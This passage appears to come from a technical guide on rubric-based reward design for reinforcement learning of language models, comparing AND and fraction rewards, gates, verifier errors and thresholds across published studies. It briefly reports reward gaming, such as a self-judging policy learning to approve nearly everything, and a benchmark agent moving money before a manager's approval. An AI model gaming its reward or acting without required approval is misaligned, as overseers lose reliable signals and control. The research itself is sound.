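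How the criteria are combined seems to matter less when no model is trained on the score. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compares ways of aggregating the same verdicts when rubrics are used only for evaluation, and neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria brought consistent gains. This is compatible with the medical results, because a sum may rank ordinary answers well and still go wrong after hundreds of training steps have favoured whatever it scores too highly.

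### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers also trained separate 4B policies for three other kinds of task. For the comparison, they scored appropriateness on 200 prompts per domain using four general criteria, so the medical figures differ from those above. The criteria cover whether an answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's context, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

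| Domain | Change from the untrained model, weighted sum | Change from the untrained model, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, grouping the criteria verbatim recovered the whole loss in the one seed for which the researchers report it. In science, it recovered only 2.6 of the 11.2 points lost, and using a holistic score or rewriting the criteria one by one recovered at most 3.2. ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the larger recovery in science required both the new groups and the new wording.

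The science rubrics are different. They average 7.5 criteria per question, and many criteria require work such as deriving a threshold energy. Mentioning the right term rarely satisfies a criterion like that, so grouping had little credit for mere mentions to remove. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the sum unchanged. The researchers also suspect that a block of demanding criteria, pasted together verbatim, overloads the judge. They cannot separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's structure, because both changed at once.

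Writing improved even under the sum, though the researchers don't settle why. Verbatim grouping added too little to distinguish from chance. Across seven benchmarks from all four domains, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the sum 45.6, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.4 points for the difference. The sum scored higher on ResearchQA, 62.9 to 61.1. Answers earn credit on that benchmark for covering a research literature thoroughly, and the ProRubric policy tended to summarise the main approaches and leave out niche ones that the sum-trained policy listed.

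## Whether to use an AND: comparisons in coding and instruction following

The medical results depended on judges reading long answers, so the judges may have caused part of any difference between rewards. Coding and simple instructions allow a cleaner comparison because programs can check most of the criteria. Three teams have trained the same models with an AND reward and with a fraction reward on tasks like these, and the reward that worked better was not the same for all three.

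### Code

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, using unit tests as the criteria. They trained on 3,521 programming problems and tested on another 403. Only the reward differed within each pair of runs, and each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem.

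The experiments measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@16 is the share of problems the policy can solve in 16 tries. One pair of runs replaced GRPO with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | Pass@1, AND | Pass@1, fraction | Pass@16, AND | Pass@16, fraction |
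|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In three of the four pairs, the two pass@1 scores are within 0.3 points of each other. The AND reward scores about two points higher on pass@16 in every pair, but the scores have no error bars and all four pairs share the same test problems, so this lead is only suggestive.

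The fraction reward sped up early training under GRPO, but training with the AND reward caught up. By the end, the two 7B policies trained with GRPO solved almost the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774, while the AND-reward policy alone solved 52 and the fraction-reward policy alone solved 45. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, which scored 40.4 on pass@1 and 55.3 on pass@16. Using the fraction reward for the first 256 steps and the AND reward for the rest scored 40.6 and 57.8, about the same as using the AND reward throughout.

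Yamashita and colleagues found equally small differences. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, Qwen3-4B solved 66.5% of problems with the AND reward and 66.6% with the fraction reward, averaged over three seeds. Qwen3-0.6B solved 41.5% and 42.5%, respectively. On the introductory problems of APPS, a set of competition-style tasks, a 1.5B coding model solved 23.6% with the AND reward and 23.3% with the fraction reward, in one run each. The fraction reward directly optimises the average share of tests passed, but it did not reliably produce a higher share than the AND reward. On MBPP, that share was 71.5% with the AND reward and 71.2% with the fraction reward for Qwen3-4B, and 47.0% and 48.6% for Qwen3-0.6B.

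### Why partial credit did little for code

Li and colleagues found at least three different fraction rewards in 77.5% of the groups whose programs did not all get the same one. This ruled out one possible reason, that partial scores are rare because programs tend to pass all the tests or none.

They then tested whether the updates moved the policy toward correct programs. They took an early checkpoint from a run with the fraction reward and chose 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. For each problem, they made one small update using the fraction rewards of those 16 programs and measured the change in the policy's probability of writing a correct program that DeepSeek-R1 had written. The change was close to zero. When they added a rewritten version of the correct program to the 16 samples and repeated the update, the correct program became noticeably more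 likely under either reward.

The update was weak because programs in the same group pushed the model in opposite directions. In one problem, the program must compute a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12345. One sampled program multiplied all the entries together and then divided, which passed 84% of the tests before the numbers grew so large that it timed out. Another used a workable approach but passed fewer tests because of a bug. The fraction reward made the first program more likely and the second less likely, although the second was closer to a correct solution.

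To see how common this was, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that a small patch could fix and those that took a wrong approach, such as a heuristic fitted to the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds. On 116 of those 318, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one. On 225 of the 392 problems, a program with a wrong approach got a positive advantage while a fixable one got a negative advantage.

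An AND reward avoids these misdirected updates only because the model learns nothing from such groups. The probe also covers only single steps from one checkpoint, so it cannot fully explain how a long run turns out, but it does show why a denser reward isn't necessarily more useful.

### Instruction following

The clearest win for an AND reward comes from He and colleagues, who trained Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model than the others compared here, and evaluated it on their AdvancedIF benchmark. A fine-tuned judge checked each criterion during training. The mixed reward in the table is the average of the AND reward and the fraction reward.

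| Reward | Single-turn instructions | Multi-turn conversations | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| AND | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Mixed | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

Stricter rewards seem to work better judging by the reported averages, but the mixed reward's three scores average 52.8, which would put it below the fraction reward. The mixed reward's reported average is the same as its single-turn score, so one of the two may be a copying error.

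The fraction reward's scores are also strange. Compared with the starting model, it lost 10.9 points on single-turn instructions but gained 13.4 on multi-turn conversations, where it beat the AND reward by 8. The row would look more ordinary with those two scores swapped, and the average would stay the same. The benchmark has 1,645 prompts, so the AND reward's 4.5-point lead over the fraction reward is probably too large to come from the choice of prompts alone. But the table doesn't give error bars or the number of runs, and repeating the training could produce a different gap.

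Yamashita and colleagues compared the rewards on smaller models, using automatic checks. IFM5 prompts have one to five constraints, and MulDimIF prompts have up to eight. MathIF combines a maths problem with one to three constraints on how to write the answer, and its joint score counts only answers that are correct and meet every constraint. The researchers ran MathIF with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

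| Task | Model | Before training | AND | Fraction | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 27.1 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 57.1 ± 1.7 | 3 |
| MulDimIF | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.3 | 88.3 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 1.0 | 3 |
| MathIF, without thinking | Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 1 |
| MathIF, with thinking | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.2 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 1 |

The first two differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. On MathIF without thinking, the two policies learned different things, although their joint scores differ by only four of the 420 test examples. The one trained on the fraction reward met every writing constraint in 76.0% of its answers, compared with 55.7% for the one trained on the AND reward, but it got the maths right less often (27.1% against 31.4%). The fraction reward seems to have let the easy constraints compensate for the harder maths.

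With thinking, the policy trained on the fraction reward did better on both parts. It met all the writing constraints in 70.5% of answers, compared with 41.9% for the policy trained on the AND reward, and got the maths right in 38.8%, compared with 27.1%.

### How much the starting pass rate matters

An AND reward is given only when an output passes every criterion, so it might do worse than other rewards mainly when the starting model rarely produces such an output. Yamashita and colleagues tested this in a controlled version of FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. The program receives a number and must return "Fizz" if it is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if it is divisible by both, and otherwise the number itself. A small policy fills in three branches of the program by choosing a divisor and one of the three words for each. The program meets one criterion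 for each number from 1 to 60 that it handles correctly.

Exactly two of the possible programs are correct. The researchers varied how hard these were to find by changing the largest divisor the policy could choose. The target was a policy that writes a correct program 90% of the time, reached using at most 512,000 sampled programs.

| Largest divisor | Chance that a random program is correct | Seeds reaching the target, AND | Seeds reaching the target, fraction |
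|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 37,000 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 30 | 1 in 329,000 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 | 1 in 2.8 million | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The AND reward works when the policy finds a few full passes by chance, and it fails when the budget is too small to find any. Training on the fraction reward can also get stuck. With the divisors changed to 3 and 11, 33 was the only number divisible by both among the tested numbers, so a program that got it wrong could still earn 59/60 of the reward. After 153,600 programs, the five policies trained on the fraction reward passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. One of them eventually reached the target, while none of the five trained on the AND reward did.

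Language models usually start with a much higher pass rate, but that rate does not predict which reward will work better. Before training on IFM5, the AND reward gave a signal in 17.7% of the sampled groups and the fraction reward in 47.7%, yet the AND reward finished only 0.7 points behind. On MathIF with thinking, the AND reward gave a signal in more groups (26.4%) but finished 8.1 points behind. The MathIF model also started with nearly the same joint score with and without thinking, yet the AND reward beat the fraction reward only without thinking.

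A scoring rule may explain why the AND reward did worse on MathIF. When the model reasons before answering, its answer fails every criterion if it runs out of space before it finishes reasoning. The policy trained on the AND reward met 46.5% of the writing constraints on average, and all of them in 41.9% of its answers. The narrow gap suggests that many answers failed everything at once, as unfinished answers do. A fraction reward gives the policy some credit for finishing even if the maths is wrong, whereas an AND reward gives credit only if everything else is right too. This is an inference from two averages in a single run, but it would explain why the policy trained on the AND reward did worse on the maths as well as on the constraints.

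### The benchmark and the number of criteria

The AND reward had no consistent lead on the scores for IFM5, MulDimIF and MathIF or on pass@1 in coding, although all of these count only complete success. He and colleagues suggest that the AND reward won on AdvancedIF because that benchmark, like the reward, counts only complete success, but this cannot explain why the studies disagree.

The number of criteria does not explain which reward does better either. On IFM5, the AND reward led by 0.6 points for prompts with one constraint. The fraction reward led by 2.9 points with three constraints, but by only 0.2 with four and 0.7 with five. On the hardest level of MulDimIF, which has four to eight constraints, the fraction reward led by 2.6 points, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.4. These results are weak evidence that longer lists favour the fraction reward, but the AND reward won on the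 three AdvancedIF categories, which average between six and ten criteria per prompt.

### Noisy judges

He and colleagues also suggest that the fraction reward performed worse because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. This explanation is incomplete, because their AND reward uses the same verdicts. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soft-SVeRL* that partial credit can reduce the effect of a judge's mistakes, because averaging several verdicts cancels some of the errors.

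Dash and colleagues trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, on about 56,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, and a judge checked the answers item by item to give a fraction reward. In a second set of runs, the judge gave one pass-or-fail verdict on the whole answer. The starting model scored 73.9 on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training raised the score to 84.2 with the fraction reward and 80.8 with the single verdict. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the fraction reward lost its advantage, scoring 85.0 against 85.6 for the single verdict.

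The smaller judge was less accurate on whole answers than on single constraints. It recognised 47.7% of the answers that met every constraint, but 87.3% of the individual constraints that an answer met. It correctly identified 66.2% of the answers that missed at least one constraint and 71.7% of the individual constraints that an answer missed.

Dash and colleagues also derive when averaging should help. Suppose K verdicts have independent errors. The variance of their average is then at most 1/(4K), whereas a single verdict can have a variance of up to 1/4. The drawback is that incomplete answers now earn something. For an incomplete answer, the fraction reward is guaranteed to give an update at least as close to the ideal one, in mean squared error, if

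(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here Δ is the share of criteria that the answer actually meets, q is the rate at which the judge correctly rejects whole answers, and q′ is the same rate for single items. The term α′ is the judge's hit rate on single items plus q′, minus 1. Each side is the average squared reward that an incomplete answer receives. The ideal reward for such an answer is zero.

With five criteria and the smaller judge's measured error rates, the condition holds only for answers that meet at most two criteria. For an answer that misses just one, the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.34, so the guarantee does not cover near misses. Partial credit may still work on them. GRPO responds only to differences within a group, so a reward that is too generous to every answer does less harm than the condition implies.

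The single verdict also differs from an AND reward built from separate verdicts, which the study did not use in training. Based on the measured error rates, and assuming independent errors, the smaller judge would pass a complete answer on all of five criteria about 51% of the time and an answer missing one criterion about 16% of the time. Its single verdict passes 48% of complete answers and 34% of incomplete ones. The AND reward would therefore be better at telling them apart, and the fraction reward's 3.4-point lead over the single verdict is not evidence against an AND reward. The AND reward would work less well with a longer list, since a complete answer would earn it only 26% of the time with ten criteria.

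The checklist and the judge affected the results more than the choice between these two rewards did. After 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score was 75.1 with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4 with DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9 with the prompts' true constraints. When the starting model judged responses against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training produced no gain.

The results were worse when the policy kept judging itself as it trained. It learned to approve nearly everything, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the policy on labelled verdicts, taking several votes per item and penalising lenient grading. The best of these runs reached 77.0 after 100 steps.

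### Learning from comparisons instead of a total

Yamashita and colleagues designed POLPO to learn from incomplete answers without deciding how much each criterion is worth. It uses Pareto dominance, under which one answer beats another only if it passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more.

Suppose program A passes the first two of three tests, program B passes only the third, and program C passes only the first. A beats C, but B is not comparable with either, because it passes a test that they both fail and fails one that they both pass. An AND reward gives all three programs 0. A fraction reward puts A above B, even though the results don't show that the first two tests matter more than the third. POLPO ranks only A above C. A program that passes every test still beats any program that doesn't.

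To turn these comparisons into an update, POLPO gives each answer y to a prompt x the score

s(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting model and β is a constant. The score rises as the policy makes the answer more likely than the starting model did. A standard statistical model of rankings, called Plackett–Luce, converts the scores into a probability for every possible order of the answers. It fills first place with a probability proportional to the exponential of each score, then fills second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Training increases the total probability of all the orders that agree with the known comparisons. In the example, three of the six possible orders put A above C, and their probabilities add up to

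exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_C))

The score of B cancels out, so B has no direct effect on the update.

In FizzBuzz, POLPO reached the target with every seed, even in the largest search space, after about 100,000 programs or fewer on average. On the language tasks, it achieved complete success more often than GRPO did with either reward.

| Task | AND | Fraction | POLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 0.6B model | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
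| MBPP, 4B model | 66.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory | 23.6 | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF | 88.3 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MathIF, without thinking | 20.2 | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| MathIF, with thinking | 22.6 | 30.7 | 33.8 |

The gains on IFM5 and for the smaller model on MBPP clearly exceed the variation between seeds. The gains on MulDimIF and for the larger model on MBPP are less certain. The APPS and MathIF results come from single runs.

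On MBPP, both parts of the method, the comparisons and the ranking model, seem to matter. GRPO with the same comparisons scored 40.5 and 66.2 for the two models, no better than with the ordinary rewards. The ranking model scored 42.0 and 67.4 when answers were ordered by their share of tests passed. On IFM5, a simpler method that applies a standard preference loss to each pair of comparable answers reached 61.0, so POLPO's more complex objective added little there.

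In these experiments, POLPO adds about 0.1% or less to the time for a training update. It learns nothing from a group in which no answer beats another. However, in at most 1.3% of the groups the researchers examined, the answers had different results but none beat another. The researchers tested POLPO with automatic checks and models of up to 4 billion parameters. A noisy judge could cause more trouble than automatic checks, because one wrong verdict can create a false comparison or remove a real one.

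### When each reward is the better choice

A designer can start by sampling 8 or 16 answers per prompt from the starting model and counting the groups that contain both a full pass and a failure. If almost none do, training with an AND reward will probably stall, and a fraction reward or POLPO is a better starting point. On IFM5, having about 18% of these mixed groups was enough for the AND reward to catch up with the fraction reward, but this is one result with one model, not a general threshold.

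Once full passes are common enough, an AND reward makes most sense when the wrong approach can still get a high partial score, as it often can in code. It also suits a long list with one essential criterion that barely affects a fraction reward, like the number 33 among 60 inputs. A fraction reward makes more sense when meeting each criterion is useful progress in itself, or when the policy must first learn something that every other criterion depends on, such as finishing its answer. It is also safer when an unreliable judge has to check many criteria, because a single false rejection takes away the whole AND reward.

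If none of these conditions clearly applies, the designer should train with both rewards on several seeds. Yamashita and colleagues repeated four comparisons over three seeds. In those comparisons, the two rewards never differed by more than one point on complete success, while the standard deviation for a single reward was as high as 1.7 points. A designer who ran each reward only once could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

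## Choosing the criteria and setting the thresholds

The comparisons above took each list of criteria as given and varied how the verdicts were combined into a reward. A designer without a list has to write one, decide which criteria can cancel the reward, measure how often each verifier is wrong, and set pass marks for the criteria that produce scores. Some of these decisions will need revisiting, because the verifier for a requirement that should cancel the reward may turn out to be too unreliable to use that way.

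### Which criteria should be gates

A gate is a criterion whose failure sets the reward, or a named part of it, to zero or close to zero. Failing a graded criterion only loses some credit. A strict AND reward makes every criterion a gate, but few rubrics contain only essential requirements. One test for a gate is whether the user would be better off with no answer than with one that fails the criterion. In the refund example, the company would rather pass the message to an employee than send the wrong refund date, so the date should be a gate. It would still send a 160-word reply when the limit is 150, so length should be graded.

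*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) uses a similar split for 50 simulated banking tasks, in which AI agents read records, post transactions and write to colleagues. Each of the 25 single-turn tasks has two mandatory criteria, a correct main decision and completion of the required actions. Together they make up 50–60% of the weight, and failing either sets the reward to zero. Failing any other criterion lowers the reward by only that criterion's weight. In an equipment-financing task, Gemini 4 Argon lost part of an existing review note in seven of eight attempts. Preserving the note fell under a non-mandatory criterion worth 7%, so the model's average reward was still 0.939.

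Several of the multi-turn tasks have a gate that checks for approval. In one attempt, Gemini transferred $51,800 when a manager had approved only $43,650. The manager approved the larger sum three minutes later, but the attempt still scored zero because Gemini needed that approval before it moved the money.

Just two gates made the single-turn reward behave almost like an AND reward. Of 800 attempts by four models, 399 scored zero, 339 received full marks and 62 fell in between. On one task, all 32 attempts scored zero. Rupawalla did not train a model on these rewards, but a policy that performed like these four models would have learned nothing from that task.

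*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) uses a gate that still allows partial credit. Its benchmark has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in business software. An agent can earn 25 points for meeting constraints such as deadlines and stock limits, 60 for coming close to the best possible plan, and 15 for linking its records to the orders they serve. If it breaks any constraint, it loses the other 75 points but keeps partial credit for the constraints it met. A few structural violations reduce the whole score to zero. A cheap plan that delivers late therefore earns nothing for its low cost, but it can still outscore a plan that breaks most of the constraints.

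That leftover credit would matter in training. The agents met every constraint in only 25.9% of trials, so a gate that cancelled all credit would have given the other 74% the same score. When agents did meet every constraint, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for quality, so the constraints were the hard part. This benchmark still gives partial credit for them.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained with gates, using GRPO to teach three models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, to use tools safely. A rubric scores each run from −1 to 1 on four dimensions: which tools the model calls, with what inputs, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user. Failing a strict criterion gives the whole dimension a penalty score. A run that reaches the token limit before finishing gets a fixed −0.5 instead of a rubric score. A finished run with no reasoning in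 its final response loses 0.6, which stops the model from skipping reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

Such penalties can be too small. If an unfinished run scores −0.5, that equals the rubric score for meeting 25% of the criteria by weight, so a finished run that meets fewer scores worse. A finished run with no reasoning needs 55% to break even. On a prompt where the policy does badly, running out of tokens could then earn a positive advantage. A designer can avoid this by setting the score for failing a gate below the lowest score that a passing answer can get.

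On Qwen3-8B, training with this reward cut the average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while a function-calling score fell from 83.7 to 79.5. Loye and colleagues also trained with a simpler rule that amounts to an AND reward. For a harmful request, the policy received a reward of 1 only if it finished, refused and called no tools. This rule reduced the risk score to 24.2% on Qwen3-8B, but on GLM-4.7-Flash the function-calling score fell to zero. This may be because harmful requests made up 2,000 of the 2,353 training prompts, so the rule mostly rewarded the policy for not calling tools. However, a reward based on a single verdict from a safety model caused the same drop to zero, so the choice of criteria may not be the whole explanation.

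Removing only the check on the final response lowered the safety score by 12 points. Removing only the check on tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered the function-calling score by 3.8. A designer who looked only at safety would have dropped the input check and made the agent less useful. Loye and colleagues also found that a version revised by people was generally stricter than rubrics written by language models, so a designer who generates a rubric with a model should look for criteria that are too lenient or too vague.

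### Measuring a verifier before making it a gate

Every check adds a chance of rejecting a correct answer. If each check wrongly fails a correct answer at rate e, and the errors are independent, a correct answer passes all K checks with probability (1 − e)^K.

| Wrongful failures per check | 10 checks | 20 checks | 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
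| 0.5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Errors often cluster on the same answers, such as those with unusual formatting, and then more correct answers pass every check than multiplying the separate pass rates would predict. If each of ten checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, the share that passes all ten can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. A designer who has labelled answers should therefore measure the pass rate of the whole set of checks as well as multiplying the separate rates.

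Wrongly rejecting a correct reply can also push training in the wrong direction. Suppose two of eight replies meet all ten criteria, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct reply. Both replies earn the reward 36% of the time. In 48% of cases only one does, and GRPO then gives the other correct reply the same negative advantage as the six bad ones. In the remaining 16%, neither earns it and the group provides no training signal.

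Long lists of gates are practical only if the verifiers are almost perfect. The hardest tasks in Rana and Ivanov's benchmark average about 123 checks each. If each check wrongly failed 1% of the time, a correct plan would pass only 29% of the time. The checks are programs, though, and Rana and Ivanov tested them by submitting a known best solution to each of the 300 tasks, all of which received full marks. They also tested an agent that did nothing, and it scored zero on every task. This second test is worth running even when it seems unnecessary, because in an earlier benchmark they cite, do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline tasks.

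A reference solution tests only one correct method, and a gate may still reject others. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, an agent has to refund two returned payments minus fees. It can credit the net amounts, or credit the full amounts and charge the fees separately. The check looks at the combined effect on the account, so it accepts both methods and rejects an agent that deducts the fees twice, which happened in 27 of 32 attempts. A check that required one sequence of entries would also have rejected some correct work.

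Judges need to be checked against human labels. Agreement between two judges is easier to measure, but they may make the same mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with Rupawalla's main judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 97.0% of the single-turn criteria that needed a judge. At least one of them was wrong on the other 3%, so their average error rate was at least 1.5% and could be much higher.

The sample also has to be large enough. A verifier that passes all 100 correct answers in a sample could still wrongly fail up to about 3% of correct answers in general, at the 95% confidence level. Ten independent verifiers with that error rate would together reject 26% of correct answers.

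A verifier can also be consistent but measure the wrong thing. *DiMOS* (2026), a paper on steering generative models towards several scientific design goals, reports results for methods that used a hard gate. Between 14% and 77% of their designs passed a proxy for one criterion, but only 1.6–4.7% passed the exact version. The paper's own method reached 99.7% on the proxy and 85.2% on the exact version. A designer should compare a proxy with the exact check on a sample before putting the proxy in the reward.

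### Program checks and judge checks

*Precision over Diversity* (Zeng, Liu et al., January 2026) tested whether a narrow set of accurate criteria trains a model better than a broad set that includes unreliable ones. The researchers used GRPO with an AND reward on 22,000 instruction-following prompts. Programs checked constraints such as word counts in 22.3% of the prompts, and a Qwen3-32B judge checked constraints such as tone in the rest. They trained four models on each part alone and on both together, then averaged the results over five benchmarks.

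| Model | Untrained | Program-checked prompts | Judge-checked prompts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |

Training on program-checked prompts worked better than training on judge-checked ones for every model, even though there were far fewer program-checked prompts. The paper also claims that program-checked prompts consistently beat a mixture of the two, but the mixture has a slightly higher average on two of the four models. Three of the five benchmarks contain only program-checked constraints, which favours training on the same kind. On CFBench, which uses a judge and includes constraints such as style, the mixture scored two or three points higher than program-checked prompts alone on two models and was never worse. Dropping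 every criterion that needs a judge therefore loses some performance, though only a little here.

To measure the verifiers, three experts labelled 200 examples. The program checker had a precision of 96.0%, which the paper describes as agreement with human judgement, and it caught 81.2% of bad responses. On the constraints that needed a judge, Qwen3-32B had a precision of 74.5% and caught only 20.9% of bad responses when it assessed all the constraints at once. When it assessed them one at a time, these figures rose to 83.5% and 54.7%. For an AND reward, the judge should therefore assess each criterion separately, even though this takes more calls.

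Zeng and colleagues call the program checker near-perfect, but it missed almost a fifth of the bad responses. Neither of their two measures gives the rate at which a verifier rejects good responses, which a designer needs for the arithmetic above. Their noise experiment also covers only the opposite error, accepting bad responses. They randomly changed some rewards to 1 regardless of the verifier's result. Changing up to 10% of the rewards did no harm, but higher rates lowered performance.

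They then removed training prompts on which the policy never earned a reward in a short pilot run, and allowed at most one judge-checked constraint per prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 57.3 with the original mixture to 62.7 with the filter alone and 64.8 with both changes. On the 32B model, the two changes together raised the average from 65.0 to 70.6 and cut the time per training step by 58%.

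The researchers attribute the filter's benefit to less noise in the reward. But under their AND reward, a prompt where no response passes gives no signal, so removing it mainly makes room in each batch for prompts that give one. This could explain much of the gain even if the reward became no more accurate. The limit on judge-checked constraints, which added about two points, is better evidence for their argument.

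### Setting the pass mark

A designer can choose pass marks by sampling answers from the starting model and looking at the distribution of scores. Suppose the scores on three criteria are independent. If each pass mark is at the median, 12.5% of answers pass all three, and about 34% of groups of eight answers contain none that do. If only the top quarter of answers passes each criterion, 1.6% pass all three, and 88% of groups contain none that do. For 20% of answers to pass all three, each mark should admit about 58%. Real scores are seldom independent, so the designer should count how many sampled answers pass every criterion.

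Setting the thresholds from the model's median answer gives the policy something to learn from, but the thresholds then reflect what the model already does, which may be far below what users need. An AND reward also gives no extra reward for exceeding a threshold.

The designer can instead set the threshold according to the user's needs. Sometimes the threshold is obvious, such as a legal limit or the amount a manager approved. In one banking task, GPT-6.1 Sol made a loan payment $20.47 below the approved sum in five attempts. All five scored zero because the approval covered an exact amount. For a judge's score, the designer can ask users which answers they would accept and find the score that best separates those from the rest. However, the starting model may almost never reach a threshold set this way, which would leave most groups without a signal.

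A designer can also start with a threshold the model sometimes reaches and raise it during training. This combines the advantages of both methods, but someone has to decide when to raise the threshold, and average rewards from before and after each change aren't comparable. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) includes "dynamic cutoff adjustment" in its reward and tests its contribution by removing it, but it trains models to design molecules.

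A threshold that rises during training should stop at the level the user needs. Lu and Jiang's conciseness target had no such limit and kept getting stricter as the answers got shorter.

The pass mark also affects how often a noisy judge rejects good answers. Suppose the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. An answer that deserves one point more than the mark will fail about 16% of the time, and an answer that deserves exactly the mark will fail half the time. The designer should therefore measure how often good answers fail after choosing the mark, and again after each change to it.

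### A threshold on trust in the measure

A threshold can apply to how far the designer trusts a measurement, as well as to the quality of an answer. Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, used a threshold of this kind in a search for cancer drugs. They wanted molecules that block a protein called EGFR, resist breakdown in the body and pass through cell membranes. Three machine-learning models predicted these properties. Such models tend to be unreliable on molecules unlike their training data, and a search for high scores can lead to those molecules.

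Their system, DyRAMO, compares each new molecule with the training data of each predictor. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on shared structural features. If the molecule's similarity is below the threshold for any predictor, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is a weighted geometric mean of the three predicted properties, converted to a common scale. When the researchers left out the similarity requirement, the search found molecules that had excellent predicted scores but looked nothing like known EGFR drugs.

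If the thresholds are too strict, no molecule may be close enough to all three sets of training data, and if they are too loose, the predictions can't be trusted. Yoshizawa and colleagues rated a combination of thresholds by multiplying a measure of how strict they were by the average reward of the best 10% of molecules. With 80 possible values per threshold, there were 512,000 combinations. They tried 10 at random and then used Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from earlier results, to choose 30 more. The selected thresholds were 0.66 for blocking EGFR, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for permeability. The search rediscovered gefitinib, an approved EGFR drug, even though the researchers had removed approved EGFR drugs from the predictors' training data.

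Each of those 40 trials was a complete design run. Repeating the procedure with a language model would mean 40 training runs, which few teams could afford. The procedure also becomes harder with more criteria. With 13 properties, the researchers considered only three values per threshold, and most of the chosen thresholds were low.

A fixed version of the idea is practical, however. A designer who has tested a judge only on answers of up to 3,000 characters could fail any answer longer than that. This length gate could have limited the very long answers in the medical experiments. It would also reject good long answers, so the designer should raise the limit as more labels become available.

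### A specification for the refund reply

The specification below applies these steps to the customer-service reply. The error rates are invented, but a designer could measure them by having support staff label replies from the starting model. Staff should also label some otherwise good replies that contain one deliberate flaw, such as a refund date that is a day late. Rupawalla used this kind of test on the banking tasks, with payments that were wrong by one cent.

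| Criterion | Role | Verifier | Threshold | Good replies wrongly failed | Bad replies wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund date | Gate | Program | Matches the order system | 1% | 0% |
| Order number | Gate | Program | Matches the order system | 0% | 0% |
| No promise of a discount | Gate | Judge | No stated or implied promise | 4% | 6% |
| Length | Graded | Program | Full credit up to 150 words, none from 200 | 0% | 0% |
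| Apology | Graded | Judge, 1 to 10 | 6 at first, 7 later | 12% | 15% |

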